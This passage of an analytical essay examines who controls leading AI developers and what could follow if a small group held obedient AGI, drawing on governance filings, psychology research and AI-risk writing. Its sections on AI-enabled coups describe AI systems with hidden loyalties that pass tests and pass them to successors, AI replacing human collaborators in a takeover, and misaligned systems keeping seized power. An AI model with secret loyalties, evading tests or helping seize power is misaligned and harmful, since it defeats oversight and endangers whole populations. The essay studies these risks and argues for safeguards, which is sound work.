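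In practice the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to decide the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Trustees choose new trustees and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. One of the five trustee seats was empty when the company went public, so eleven people (seven founders and four trustees) could choose the whole board.

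A majority of the founders must agree on how to use their share of the votes. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders lose their share if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members are the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. This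 gives his view some support, though the former Fed chairman presumably has experience refusing powerful people.

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy. In October, before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left its directors without a majority. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

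### The other developers, and governments

Google DeepMind has no separate body of this kind. It belongs to Alphabet, and its leaders spent years asking for more legal independence before Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's proxy statements show that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes, because most of their shares carry ten votes each.

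xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. A regulatory filing from before the merger gave Elon Musk about 42% of SpaceX's shares and about 79% of its votes. With a majority like that, one person can choose the whole board, which nobody can do alone at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The leading Chinese developers also have powerful insiders. According to company records from early 2025, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, held about 84% of the company. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors. But these rights give them less control than they would in America. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (2017) requires every organization to support the state's intelligence work. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, which Alibaba's founder Jack Ma controlled, two days before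 trading was due to start.

The US government has strong powers too, as its twenty-day ban on Anthropic's best models showed. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. But American companies can challenge the government in court. In early 2026, the Department of War wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors.

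Security services matter even though they have no seat on any of these boards, because they buy AI, work in secret, and already employ people who are allowed to use force. A government that nationalized an AI company, or put enough pressure on it, might in practice hand control to its security services.

### What happened when a board used its power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was back, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The episode is evidence that the legal right to remove a chief executive can give a board very little power in practice. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so the episode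 doesn't show a safety-minded board losing to a reckless chief executive.

The board lost because OpenAI needed its employees and they threatened to leave. If AI systems did the employees' work, a board could dismiss a chief executive over the staff's objections. A chief executive whom the AI systems obeyed could also ignore the staff, and possibly the board. Employees would be less able to rescue a popular leader or abandon a bad one, and it would matter much more who can give the AI systems orders.

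Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, doubts that anybody in this world is very independent. He estimates that a Bay Area engineer has about 600 colleagues over a decade and that each of them has 600 more, which makes 360,000 people, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce. He admits that the circles overlap, but this supports his main point, because it means people in a small field such as AI safety know one another even better than the calculation suggests.

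Financial commitments also limit the people who control AI companies. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover those twelve months of payments. But the commitments would make it hard for anyone running the company, whatever their character, to stop its growth. Several suppliers also have contractual rights over its financing, though Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

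### Whether leadership attracts the wrong people

Psychologists have tested a version of the popular idea that bad people rise to the top by studying psychopathic traits, which include callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 samples and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with being an effective leader was about −0.04. The link with becoming a leader appeared among men but was nearly absent among women.

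A correlation of 0.07 means that psychopathic traits account for only about half of one percent of the differences in who becomes a leader. But the heads of AI companies are unusually successful leaders, and a weak tendency can matter more at the extremes. Suppose that both leadership and psychopathic traits follow a bell curve. People at a level of success that only about one in 740 reaches would then average 0.21 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathic traits. About 3.6% of them would be more than two standard deviations above it, compared with 2.3% of everyone. If the correlation were three times as large, that share would be about 8%.

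Even fairly severe selection of this kind leaves the great majority of leaders without unusually strong psychopathic traits. But this calculation depends on its assumptions, and few people in those 92 samples ran anything nearly as important as OpenAI. The relationship could be stronger at the very top, or weaker, since investors and colleagues watch a founder for years.

Journalists' favorite figure for psychopathy among managers comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare. They assessed 203 people whom seven companies had chosen for management development programs, and 8 of them, or about 4%, reached the usual cutoff for psychopathy. The usual estimate for the general population is around 1%. The high scorers got good ratings for charisma and presentation but poor ones for job performance, which is a worrying combination in somebody who might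 run an AI company. But with only eight high scorers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, even if the 203 had been a random sample of managers, which they weren't.

These studies are no basis for diagnosing a particular chief executive, but they can help estimate the risk in a group. If ten people each had a 4% chance of being a psychopath, and the chances were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them was. How alarming that is depends on how power is divided. If any one of the ten could cause a catastrophe alone, a one-in-three chance is terribly high. If only one of them ends up with decisive power, the chance that this person is a psychopath is 4%, or higher if psychopaths are more likely to win that power.

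Psychopathy is also a poor proxy for the trait that matters to the premise. A tyrant can love his family and feel sincere remorse, and a person with no warmth may want only to be rich. We can learn very little from research on psychopathic traits about how many of the people who might control AGI would refuse to give up power because they were sure they were right. Someone who believes that AGI will decide the future, and that he is the safest person to build it, has strong reasons to seek control of it and keep it.

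### Whether a race rewards recklessness

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the two companies he had worked for were racing to superintelligence. A race can put the wrong people in the lead even if every competitor starts with good intentions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of this, in which every team can go faster by putting less effort into safety, and the fastest team wins. In the model, the danger can grow when there are more teams or when they know more about one another's progress.

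A simpler calculation shows how selection alone can produce this. Each developer gets a random caution score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and doesn't change its behavior in response to the others. In one version, the least cautious developer always wins. In the other, speed depends equally on lack of caution and on skill, which is also random.

| Number of developers | Winner's average caution, if only risk matters | Winner's average caution, if skill matters equally |
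|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

With five developers, the winner is about half as cautious as the average developer, even when skill matters as much as risk-taking. This effect doesn't require anyone to be wicked, and it is much stronger than any in the research on psychopathic leaders.

The numbers depend on the assumption that caution always slows a developer down, which is only partly true. Customers avoid products that delete their files, and some researchers prefer to work for a company that takes safety seriously. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company that presents itself as the more careful one, and it caught up. Caution can slow development only slightly in some areas and a great deal in others, so a developer might be careful about everything except the pace of its research.

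But a race can lead careful people to take more risks too. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Someone who believes that will take risks they would refuse if they had no competitors. The usual justification is that a less responsible company or country would otherwise build AGI first, and every competitor can say this about the others.

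Someone reckless enough to skip a safety test to beat a rival may still have no wish to rule anybody, so the race is better evidence for a high f, the chance that steering fails, than for a high b. The race raises b mainly if the habits that win it, such as treating rules as obstacles and relying only on one's own judgment, carry over to how the winners use power. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

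The table also implies a tradeoff for people who want to prevent both disasters. A race between ten developers selects a less cautious winner than a race between two, but ten developers of similar strength can restrain one another, while a single developer without rivals faces no such restraint.

### Whether power changes people

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, gave volunteers real power over other people's money. Each leader decided how much to pay themselves and a group of followers, and could choose an option that raised the leader's own earnings but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers were more likely to take this selfish option, and so were leaders with more payout options.

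The second experiment followed leaders over repeated rounds and had 240 participants. Leaders who scored as more honest on a personality test behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is the most relevant finding in the literature for the weak argument, because it suggests that choosing honest controllers might not be enough.

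Other well-known findings about power have failed to replicate. In 2010, a study of 42 people reported that holding an expansive "power pose" for two minutes changed their hormone levels and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking, although participants did say they felt more powerful. A 2006 study reported that people who had just recalled a time when they had power were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated one of that study's experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found an effect close to zero.

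The studies that failed mostly tried to make people feel powerful for a few minutes. Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over what others received, so their result may be more robust, but it needs independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily. A student who keeps a few extra francs is also in a very different position from a chief executive with a large AI workforce, who faces far higher stakes and far more scrutiny. The experiments lasted hours, while some of the people who would control AGI have held great power for decades.

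Alternatively, power may reveal people's character, by removing the need to hide it, more than it changes it. If power corrupts, the good behavior of today's leaders so far is weak evidence of how they will behave later, when they have much more power. But if power reveals character, the behavior of those who have already held a good deal of it for years is some evidence of what they are like. Either explanation offers little reassurance about how someone would act if they no longer needed anyone's consent, because none of these leaders has been in that situation.

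### How a small group could seize control

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a few people could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They start from the fact that nobody can seize power alone. A coup needs soldiers who will obey, officials who will keep the state running, and experts who will keep quiet. These people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow expected elite troops to storm the Russian parliament, but the troops refused and the coup collapsed within days.

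AI workers could remove that obstacle. Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 64%. If AI can replace 17 of the 20, that chance falls to 14%. The replacements would also never get tired or frightened, and if steering works, they would do as they were told.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could come about:

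- **Openly loyal AI.** A head of state or a company replaces people with AI systems that obey the person at the top. A president who commanded an army of obedient robots wouldn't have to persuade any generals.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody trains an AI system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and it passes the usual tests. If it then helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Military and government departments might install such a system without knowing whom it works for.
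- **Exclusive access.** A few people get AI that is far better than anybody else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, and use it before others catch up. The most capable models spend some time inside a company before the public can use them, so a small group of insiders always has a lead.

A secret loyalty would do the most damage to the formal arrangements described above. If an engineer with access to the training process had already decided whom the AI would obey, it wouldn't matter who elected the board, and trustees would be unlikely to discover the loyalty from meeting minutes. An exclusive lead is a more natural route for a chief executive. A head of state is best placed to use openly loyal AI, because the law already puts the armed forces under his command.

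A coup also selects for ruthlessness much more strongly than promotion does. A board usually tries to appoint a decent chief executive, but a coup needs only one person with access who is willing to attempt it. If a thousand people had the necessary access over the years, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to use it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was willing. Most of the willing would fail or lose their nerve, but whoever succeeded would, by definition, be prepared to take over a country by force or deceit. The case for a high b therefore needs little support from psychology if control is gained through a coup.

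There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup would be easy. AI would have to replace most of the people whose help a coup needs, including those who carry weapons, and it can't do that yet. Rival companies are often only a few months apart, so a lead may be too short to use. Other countries would also have AI, so a company that took over the US government would still have to deal with China's. These obstacles could change, however. A company whose AI did its own research might gain a much larger lead, and governments already want to buy AI for their armed forces.

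Davidson and his colleagues propose fairly ordinary countermeasures. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They could also make sure that no small group inside a company can use its best models without leaving a record. A government could buy AI systems from several developers so that no single hidden loyalty affects all its systems. The main difficulty is that these rules would restrain the people who would have to adopt them.

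A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that one branch of the weak argument can lead to the other. Anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to monitor them, so misaligned systems could keep the power for themselves. A human coup therefore reduces the chance that nobody takes over by more than it reduces the chance that AI does. But the commenter notes that if AI systems did take a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be quite good evidence that alignment was working.

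Duncan fears a slower, entirely legal version. He thinks a handful of companies are using the fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology, which he calls "techno-feudalism by statute". Strict licensing could indeed give a few developers a permanent advantage, even if nobody intended it to. But letting anyone build the most powerful systems would make the race worse, so limits on who can build them might have to come with limits on what the remaining developers can do with them.

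### The evidence about today's leaders

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in seven short posts. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) summarizes his complaint: both companies care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He also warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources", and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

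People in a position to know took the charge seriously. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and, as paddo observes, he then published a plan to keep building.

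Coxon's resignation is fairly strong evidence, because resigning means giving something up and he had seen both companies from the inside. But his charge is that the companies are risking everyone's lives, not that anybody wants to rule. It therefore supports a higher f more directly than a higher b, although risking other people's lives without asking them is already making a very large decision on their behalf.

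As evidence on the other side, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, so at the November 20 closing price of $88.91, the pledge is worth about $17 billion per founder. People who wanted only to be rich would be unlikely to promise that. But the founders' votes are what matter for the weak argument, and the pledge doesn't reduce them. The founders' special share has 50.1% of the vote no matter how much of their wealth they give away.

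Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is better evidence. Before any court had taken its side, the company gave up favor with the most powerful government in the world to deny it uses of AI that would also be very useful to a tyrant. But the refusal also meant that a private company was deciding what a government may do with the company's technology, which looks admirable only when the company is right.

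Other signals are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he predicted that it would not slow down by itself. A month later Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals, so he was slightly too pessimistic. When OpenAI filed to go public in June, Altman wrote that AI should be widely distributed rather than in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Writing this required no sacrifice from him. The safety committee's power to halt a release is more substantial, but OpenAI accepted it in an agreement with California's attorney general, whose approval it needed to restructure.

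This evidence shows people who believe their work could kill everyone and who continue with it for reasons they find convincing. It doesn't support the claim that any current leader would be a tyrant. So b is rather uncertain for today's leaders, though probably well below one half. It is higher for anyone who takes the technology from them, and the boards, trusts and special shares would do least to stop that person.

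## Whether control by such people would be a catastrophe

A small group with obedient AGI could run the world badly without causing a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks it leads to one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. In the formula, b stands for the harm and v for the failure of correction.

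The size of b depends partly on which outcomes count as disastrous. The percentages in this table are invented and apply to futures in which steering works and a small group ends up in charge.

| Outcome | What life is like | Catastrophe, if permanent? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power | The controllers give up most of their power or accept limits that others can enforce | No | 40% |
| Unequal but comfortable | Everyone has food, medicine, leisure and personal freedom, but a few people own nearly everything and make every big decision | Disputed | 40% |
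| Oppressive | AI watches everyone, and the controllers punish dissent | Yes | 14% |
| Murderous | The controllers kill people who resist them, or whole groups they dislike | Yes | 5% |
| Permanently cruel | The controllers keep people alive and suffering | Yes | 1% |

If the last three rows count as catastrophes, b is 0.2, as in the middle case, and the total risk from AI is about 20%. Someone who also counts the comfortable outcome gets a b of 0.6 and a total of about 32%. Someone who counts only murder and cruelty gets 0.06 and about 15%. So two people could agree about what will happen and still give probabilities of doom that differ by a factor of two.

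The comfortable outcome is the hardest to classify. Most people alive today would be better off in it, and many of them already have little say over how the world is run. But they would keep their comforts only as long as the controllers wanted them to, and the controllers could turn this outcome into any of the worse ones with a single order. On the definition used here, it would be a catastrophe if it closed off most of what humanity could have become.

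Duration matters as much as severity. This standard is harsh, but a regime that murdered a tenth of humanity and fell after thirty years would not count as a catastrophe in this sense, because the survivors could rebuild.

### Whether kindness would be nearly free

The sharpest disagreement about b is in the 2026 discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. The commenter who distrusts the company heads, the government and the voters would "go with the paperclips" if the choice were between extinction by a paperclip maximizer and superhuman AI that obeyed today's powerful people. The commenter argues that the people in charge would be the sort who stayed friendly with the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein and didn't mind what he did.

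A more optimistic commenter replied that obedient AGI would let a ruler be good to people with almost no sacrifice. The ruler could ask the AI for ways to make the world better and pick one. No past ruler has been in that position, because even the most powerful had to worry about losing power and dying fairly soon. On this view, a ruler would only need to want to help people slightly more than to harm them. The commenter strongly distrusts Sam Altman, but guesses that he would probably produce a very good future as absolute ruler.

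The optimist also concedes that sociopaths seem to be overrepresented among the powerful, and that a sadist in control of the future could be worse than death for everyone else. The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but if permanent cruelty is a hundred times worse than extinction, a 1% chance of it is as bad, on average, as certain extinction. Someone who thinks that way can prefer the paperclips to a human ruler without believing that most rulers would be cruel. If they thought cruelty was rarer, or less bad than that, they would have good reason to take a chance on the ruler.

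In another discussion, a commenter who also argues that kindness would require little sacrifice guessed that 99% of humanity, and about 95% of the people in control of AGI projects, have more empathy than sadism, except in dictatorships. Someone replied that over half of all people are already too cruel or self-absorbed for such power or would be corrupted by it, and that over half of the rest would ruin things despite meaning well, which leaves fewer than a quarter who could be trusted. With the middle case's other inputs, the optimist's 5% for b puts the risk from human control at 1.6%, and the pessimist's 75% puts it at about 24%. Neither guess has much support, so it is more useful to ask what kind of ruler the argument works for.

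### An indifferent ruler

If the ruler has no particular feelings about the public, the material side of the optimist's case is strong. The world economy produces a little over $110 trillion a year, and giving 8.2 billion people $60,000 each would cost about $490 trillion. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, that would be less than half of one percent of annual output. A ruler who cared even slightly could then give everyone the income of a rich country while giving up very little.

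A ruler who doesn't care at all has no reason to spend even that. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* predicts that people with aligned AI will use it mainly to raise their own consumption, not for any grand moral project. That is reassuring if their tastes are limited, since one person can use only so many houses, but less so if they want something without limit, such as a bigger fleet of starships than a rival has. They would then have a reason to take everybody else's land and electricity. Nielsen notes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were inconvenient and could not stop them.

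Oil-rich countries are a partial test, since their rulers can be rich without a productive population. Kuwait's rulers give citizens free health care and schooling. In Equatorial Guinea, where Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979, oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per head while most of its people stayed poor. Both governments still need soldiers and some public support, so a ruler with an AI workforce would have even less reason to be generous.

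A ruler in a rich world can give people income at little cost, but giving them freedom can still threaten his rule, because people who can speak, organize and use powerful AI of their own might remove him. The low cost of generosity therefore makes the comfortable outcome more likely, but does much less to bring about shared power.

### A vindictive ruler and a mistaken one

Abundance also makes it easier for a ruler to be cruel. In the past, a ruler who wanted to hunt down every critic had to pay police and lost the critics' work. With AI, he would lose almost nothing. He could pass the test of being more kind than cruel overall by being generous to eight billion people, and still be merciless to ten million. The pessimist, who is bisexual and has trans friends, fears that kind of cruelty from voters. The commenter thinks that in the 1980s the public might well have approved a plan to "cure"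 gay people by rewriting their minds.

Whether this is a catastrophe for humanity or only for the victims depends on how many enemies the ruler has and whether he keeps finding new ones. Some rulers with nothing left to fear would lose interest in old enemies, but others have kept grudges long after they won.

A ruler who is certain of a mistaken moral view is the most serious problem for the optimist, because he easily passes the test. He wants to help, and abundance lets him do so on an enormous scale. If he believes that everyone should live by his religion, he can make sure that every child grows up in it. If he is one of the utilitarians Hendrycks fears, he may replace humanity with blissful AIs because he believes that is the kindest thing he could do.

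A superintelligent adviser could correct his factual mistakes and might talk him out of some moral ones. But if it is obedient, he can tell it to stop arguing. Longer reflection also might not bring different people to the same values. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, discusses whether people would agree about what is good after reflecting with AI's help, and includes an argument against expecting agreement. The series also warns that a pleasant society can contain an ongoing moral catastrophe. A slave-owning society whose free citizens were all content would be an example.

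The optimist has a good case that most rulers would not choose to starve or torture everyone, which should lower b for anyone who assumed they would. The case is weak when applied to rulers with strong convictions, who may be the people most likely to seek this kind of power.

### Why such rule might last

Autocracies have always depended on people who could stop cooperating. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and public pressure for democracy 30. Assassins killed another 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. In 88% of these cases, the leader fell to insiders or to a public he could not or would not suppress. A ruler whose soldiers, police and tax officials were all obedient AI systems would have far less to fear from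 either.

Surveillance would help him deal with anyone who was left. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers for a population of some 16 million, or one for every 59 people, and the regime fell anyway. AI could watch every citizen full-time and read all the reports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that automated administration removes human discretion, so no clerk could lose a file on purpose. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

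Foreign governments might still intervene, unless the ruler's country had left them too far behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become decisive if growth itself keeps speeding up. Suppose a country's output is inversely proportional to the time it has left before some future date. A country half a year ahead of its rival is then 11% richer when the rival has five years left, twice as rich when the rival has one year left, and six times as rich when the rival has about seven months left. Growth would hit physical limits before that date, but by then the leading country might be too strong to challenge.

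Still, removing the familiar threats to a ruler would make his reign very long but not permanent, unless he could also use the time to remove the threats that remain. Suppose an ordinary autocrat has a 5% chance of losing power each year, which gives him an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI removed 88% of that risk, he would have an even chance of lasting about 115 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, he would need a risk below 0.07% a year.

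### What happens when rulers die

Death has been the one limit that no autocrat could escape. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used leaders' deaths to measure how much individual rulers affect economic growth. Leaders usually lose power when things are going badly, so simply comparing a country before and after a change of leader is misleading. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more after these deaths than at other times.

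Growth did change more, and the effect was strongest for autocrats with few limits on their power. Jones and Olken found no clear effect for democratic leaders. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which over twenty years would make a country about 35% richer than it would otherwise be.

This shows that the result depends more on who the ruler is when nobody can restrain him, not that autocrats are bad on average, because an unusually good one also makes a large difference. Growth is also a narrow measure, since a murderous ruler can preside over a booming economy. But if the finding carries over to a ruler with AGI, who would face fewer limits than any of the 57, b depends heavily on which individual ends up in charge.

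A ruler's death rarely brings down the regime, but it often changes how the regime behaves. According to *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92% of cases. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death, and China's economy opened up after Mao died. AI could remove even this chance of improvement, because medicine keeps the ruler alive or because the AI continues to enforce his instructions after he dies.

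There are two reasons to doubt that the arrangement would be so stable. If a group controls the AI, its members can still plot against one another, and coups were the most common way for the leaders Svolik studied to fall. The AI may also stop obeying. Random Developer, a LessWrong user who supports a halt to AI development, compares alignment to the body's defences against cancer, which hold for a while and then fail as mutations build up. AI systems that learn and copy themselves would tend to drift similarly, because the versions that spread best would become the most common. If that is right, a thousand-year tyranny is likely to end with the AI in charge, which would hardly benefit the tyrant's subjects.

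### "Aligned with whom?"

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith writes that when people who share Yudkowsky's outlook are asked whom AI should be aligned with, they feel that they have just explained that everyone is about to die and the questioner wants to fight over a poisoned banana. He has some sympathy with this reaction, because the question can divide people and encourage a race, and it won't matter who was in charge if AI kills everyone. He still thinks the question is worth asking, because some of the main reasons to fear AI also seem to be reasons for people to fear one another.

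One of those reasons is the idea that value is fragile. Two sets of values can lead to the same choices in everyday cases but very different ones when someone with enormous power takes them to their limits. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would give money to a hospital, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with happiness, while a negative utilitarian would empty it of life to prevent suffering.

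Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If small differences in values were always fatal at the limit, most people would be paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. Nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even trust the person they will be next year after reading a persuasive book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks the fragility argument needs a much fuller account of when and why similar values lead to very different outcomes.

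Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a ruler's ratings of all possible futures have a correlation of 0.9 with yours, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve. If the ruler picks his favorite out of a million futures, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by his ratings and, on average, about 4.4 above by yours, which is an excellent result for you. Extreme power is dangerous in this way only if your ratings and the ruler's no longer agree on the extreme options, as happens with the two kinds of utilitarian.

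Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem may be less about values than about the balance of power. People get along partly because laws, rivals and elections keep any one person from taking total control, whatever that person's values. The meaning of the fourth premise then depends on the standard used to judge the outcome. If the standard is an ideal future, almost anyone would be the wrong person to have unlimited control, and studying the character of particular chief executives would be of little use. Character matters a good deal, and b is much lower, if the standard is only that people are left alive, comfortable and reasonably free.

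### Danger without a tyrant

Even if the controllers were decent, the power might still do terrible harm. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would produce a great deal of deep knowledge about nature, which is useful for both good and ill. Quantum mechanics made modern medicine and electronics possible, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. His candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, and our immune systems might fail to recognize them.

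A small number of people want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and according to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens because it was not very competent, and AI could give a similar group the competence it lacked.

The obvious defence is to train AI to refuse such requests. Nielsen thinks this is unstable, because a system that understands the world is easier to build than one that also respects limits people disagree about. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. A commenter on Nielsen's essay replied that a well-aligned superintelligence could recognize dangerous technologies early and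 decline to develop any that our institutions can't handle. That would work for systems that have this principle, but a single copy without it might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

This kind of catastrophe belongs to the human-control branch, since the AI does what somebody tells it to. It is also a reason to be careful about sharing power among more people, the usual remedy for tyranny.

### Other ways to arrange control

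One proposal is to let the public choose the AI's values. In an experiment funded by OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute asked a representative sample of 500 Americans which values a chatbot should follow in difficult conversations, such as when a user wants advice about abortion. It combined the answers into a "moral graph" that records which values participants considered wiser than others. Republicans and Democrats often agreed on the values even though they disagreed about abortion, and 75% of participants gained substantial respect for people on the other side.

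This is encouraging, and more concrete than most ideas in this area. But people can agree much more easily on how a chatbot should speak to a frightened teenager than on who may command an army. Public input also improves the AI's values only as long as the controllers can't overrule it. The LessWrong pessimist adds that the people with power would probably never adopt the scheme, and that a majority could still vote to persecute a minority.

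A second option is to have many competing controllers. *AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing the most advanced systems among several parties, and Carlsmith's point about the balance of power also supports this. No single tyrant or fanatic could then impose a mistake on everyone. But Carlsmith warns that avoiding a dictator isn't enough. Ordinary people will do badly if every powerful party is indifferent to them, however many parties there are, so those who care about them need enough power to protect them.

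Nielsen's recipe for ruin is the more direct objection. If each controller has a 0.1% chance per year of using a world-ending weapon, a single controller has about a 5% chance of doing so within fifty years. With ten controllers, the chance that at least one does is 39%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. Better defences would lower these figures, and the controllers could police one another. A commenter on Nielsen's essay suggests a compromise in which only a few countries may develop AGI and the United Nations sends observers. A few controllers under inspection seem safer than one or a hundred, although the right number depends on how well people can defend themselves against whatever AI discovers.

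The remaining option is not to build AGI, or at least not yet, which avoids both branches of the weak argument for as long as people hold off. Random Developer expects people to build superintelligence and lose control of it eventually, but points out that even a ten-year delay would give eight billion people a combined 80 billion more years of life. Some of the people who might end up in control also want the option of slowing down. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a 2026 statement whose signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

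If AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have helped to cure. A ban would also need inspectors with access to every large data center in the world, and whoever directed them would have considerable power. That power would be far easier to take back than control of a superintelligence, since the inspectors would be people who could refuse an order. The ban would also have to hold in every country with enough chips, which is a harder problem because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.
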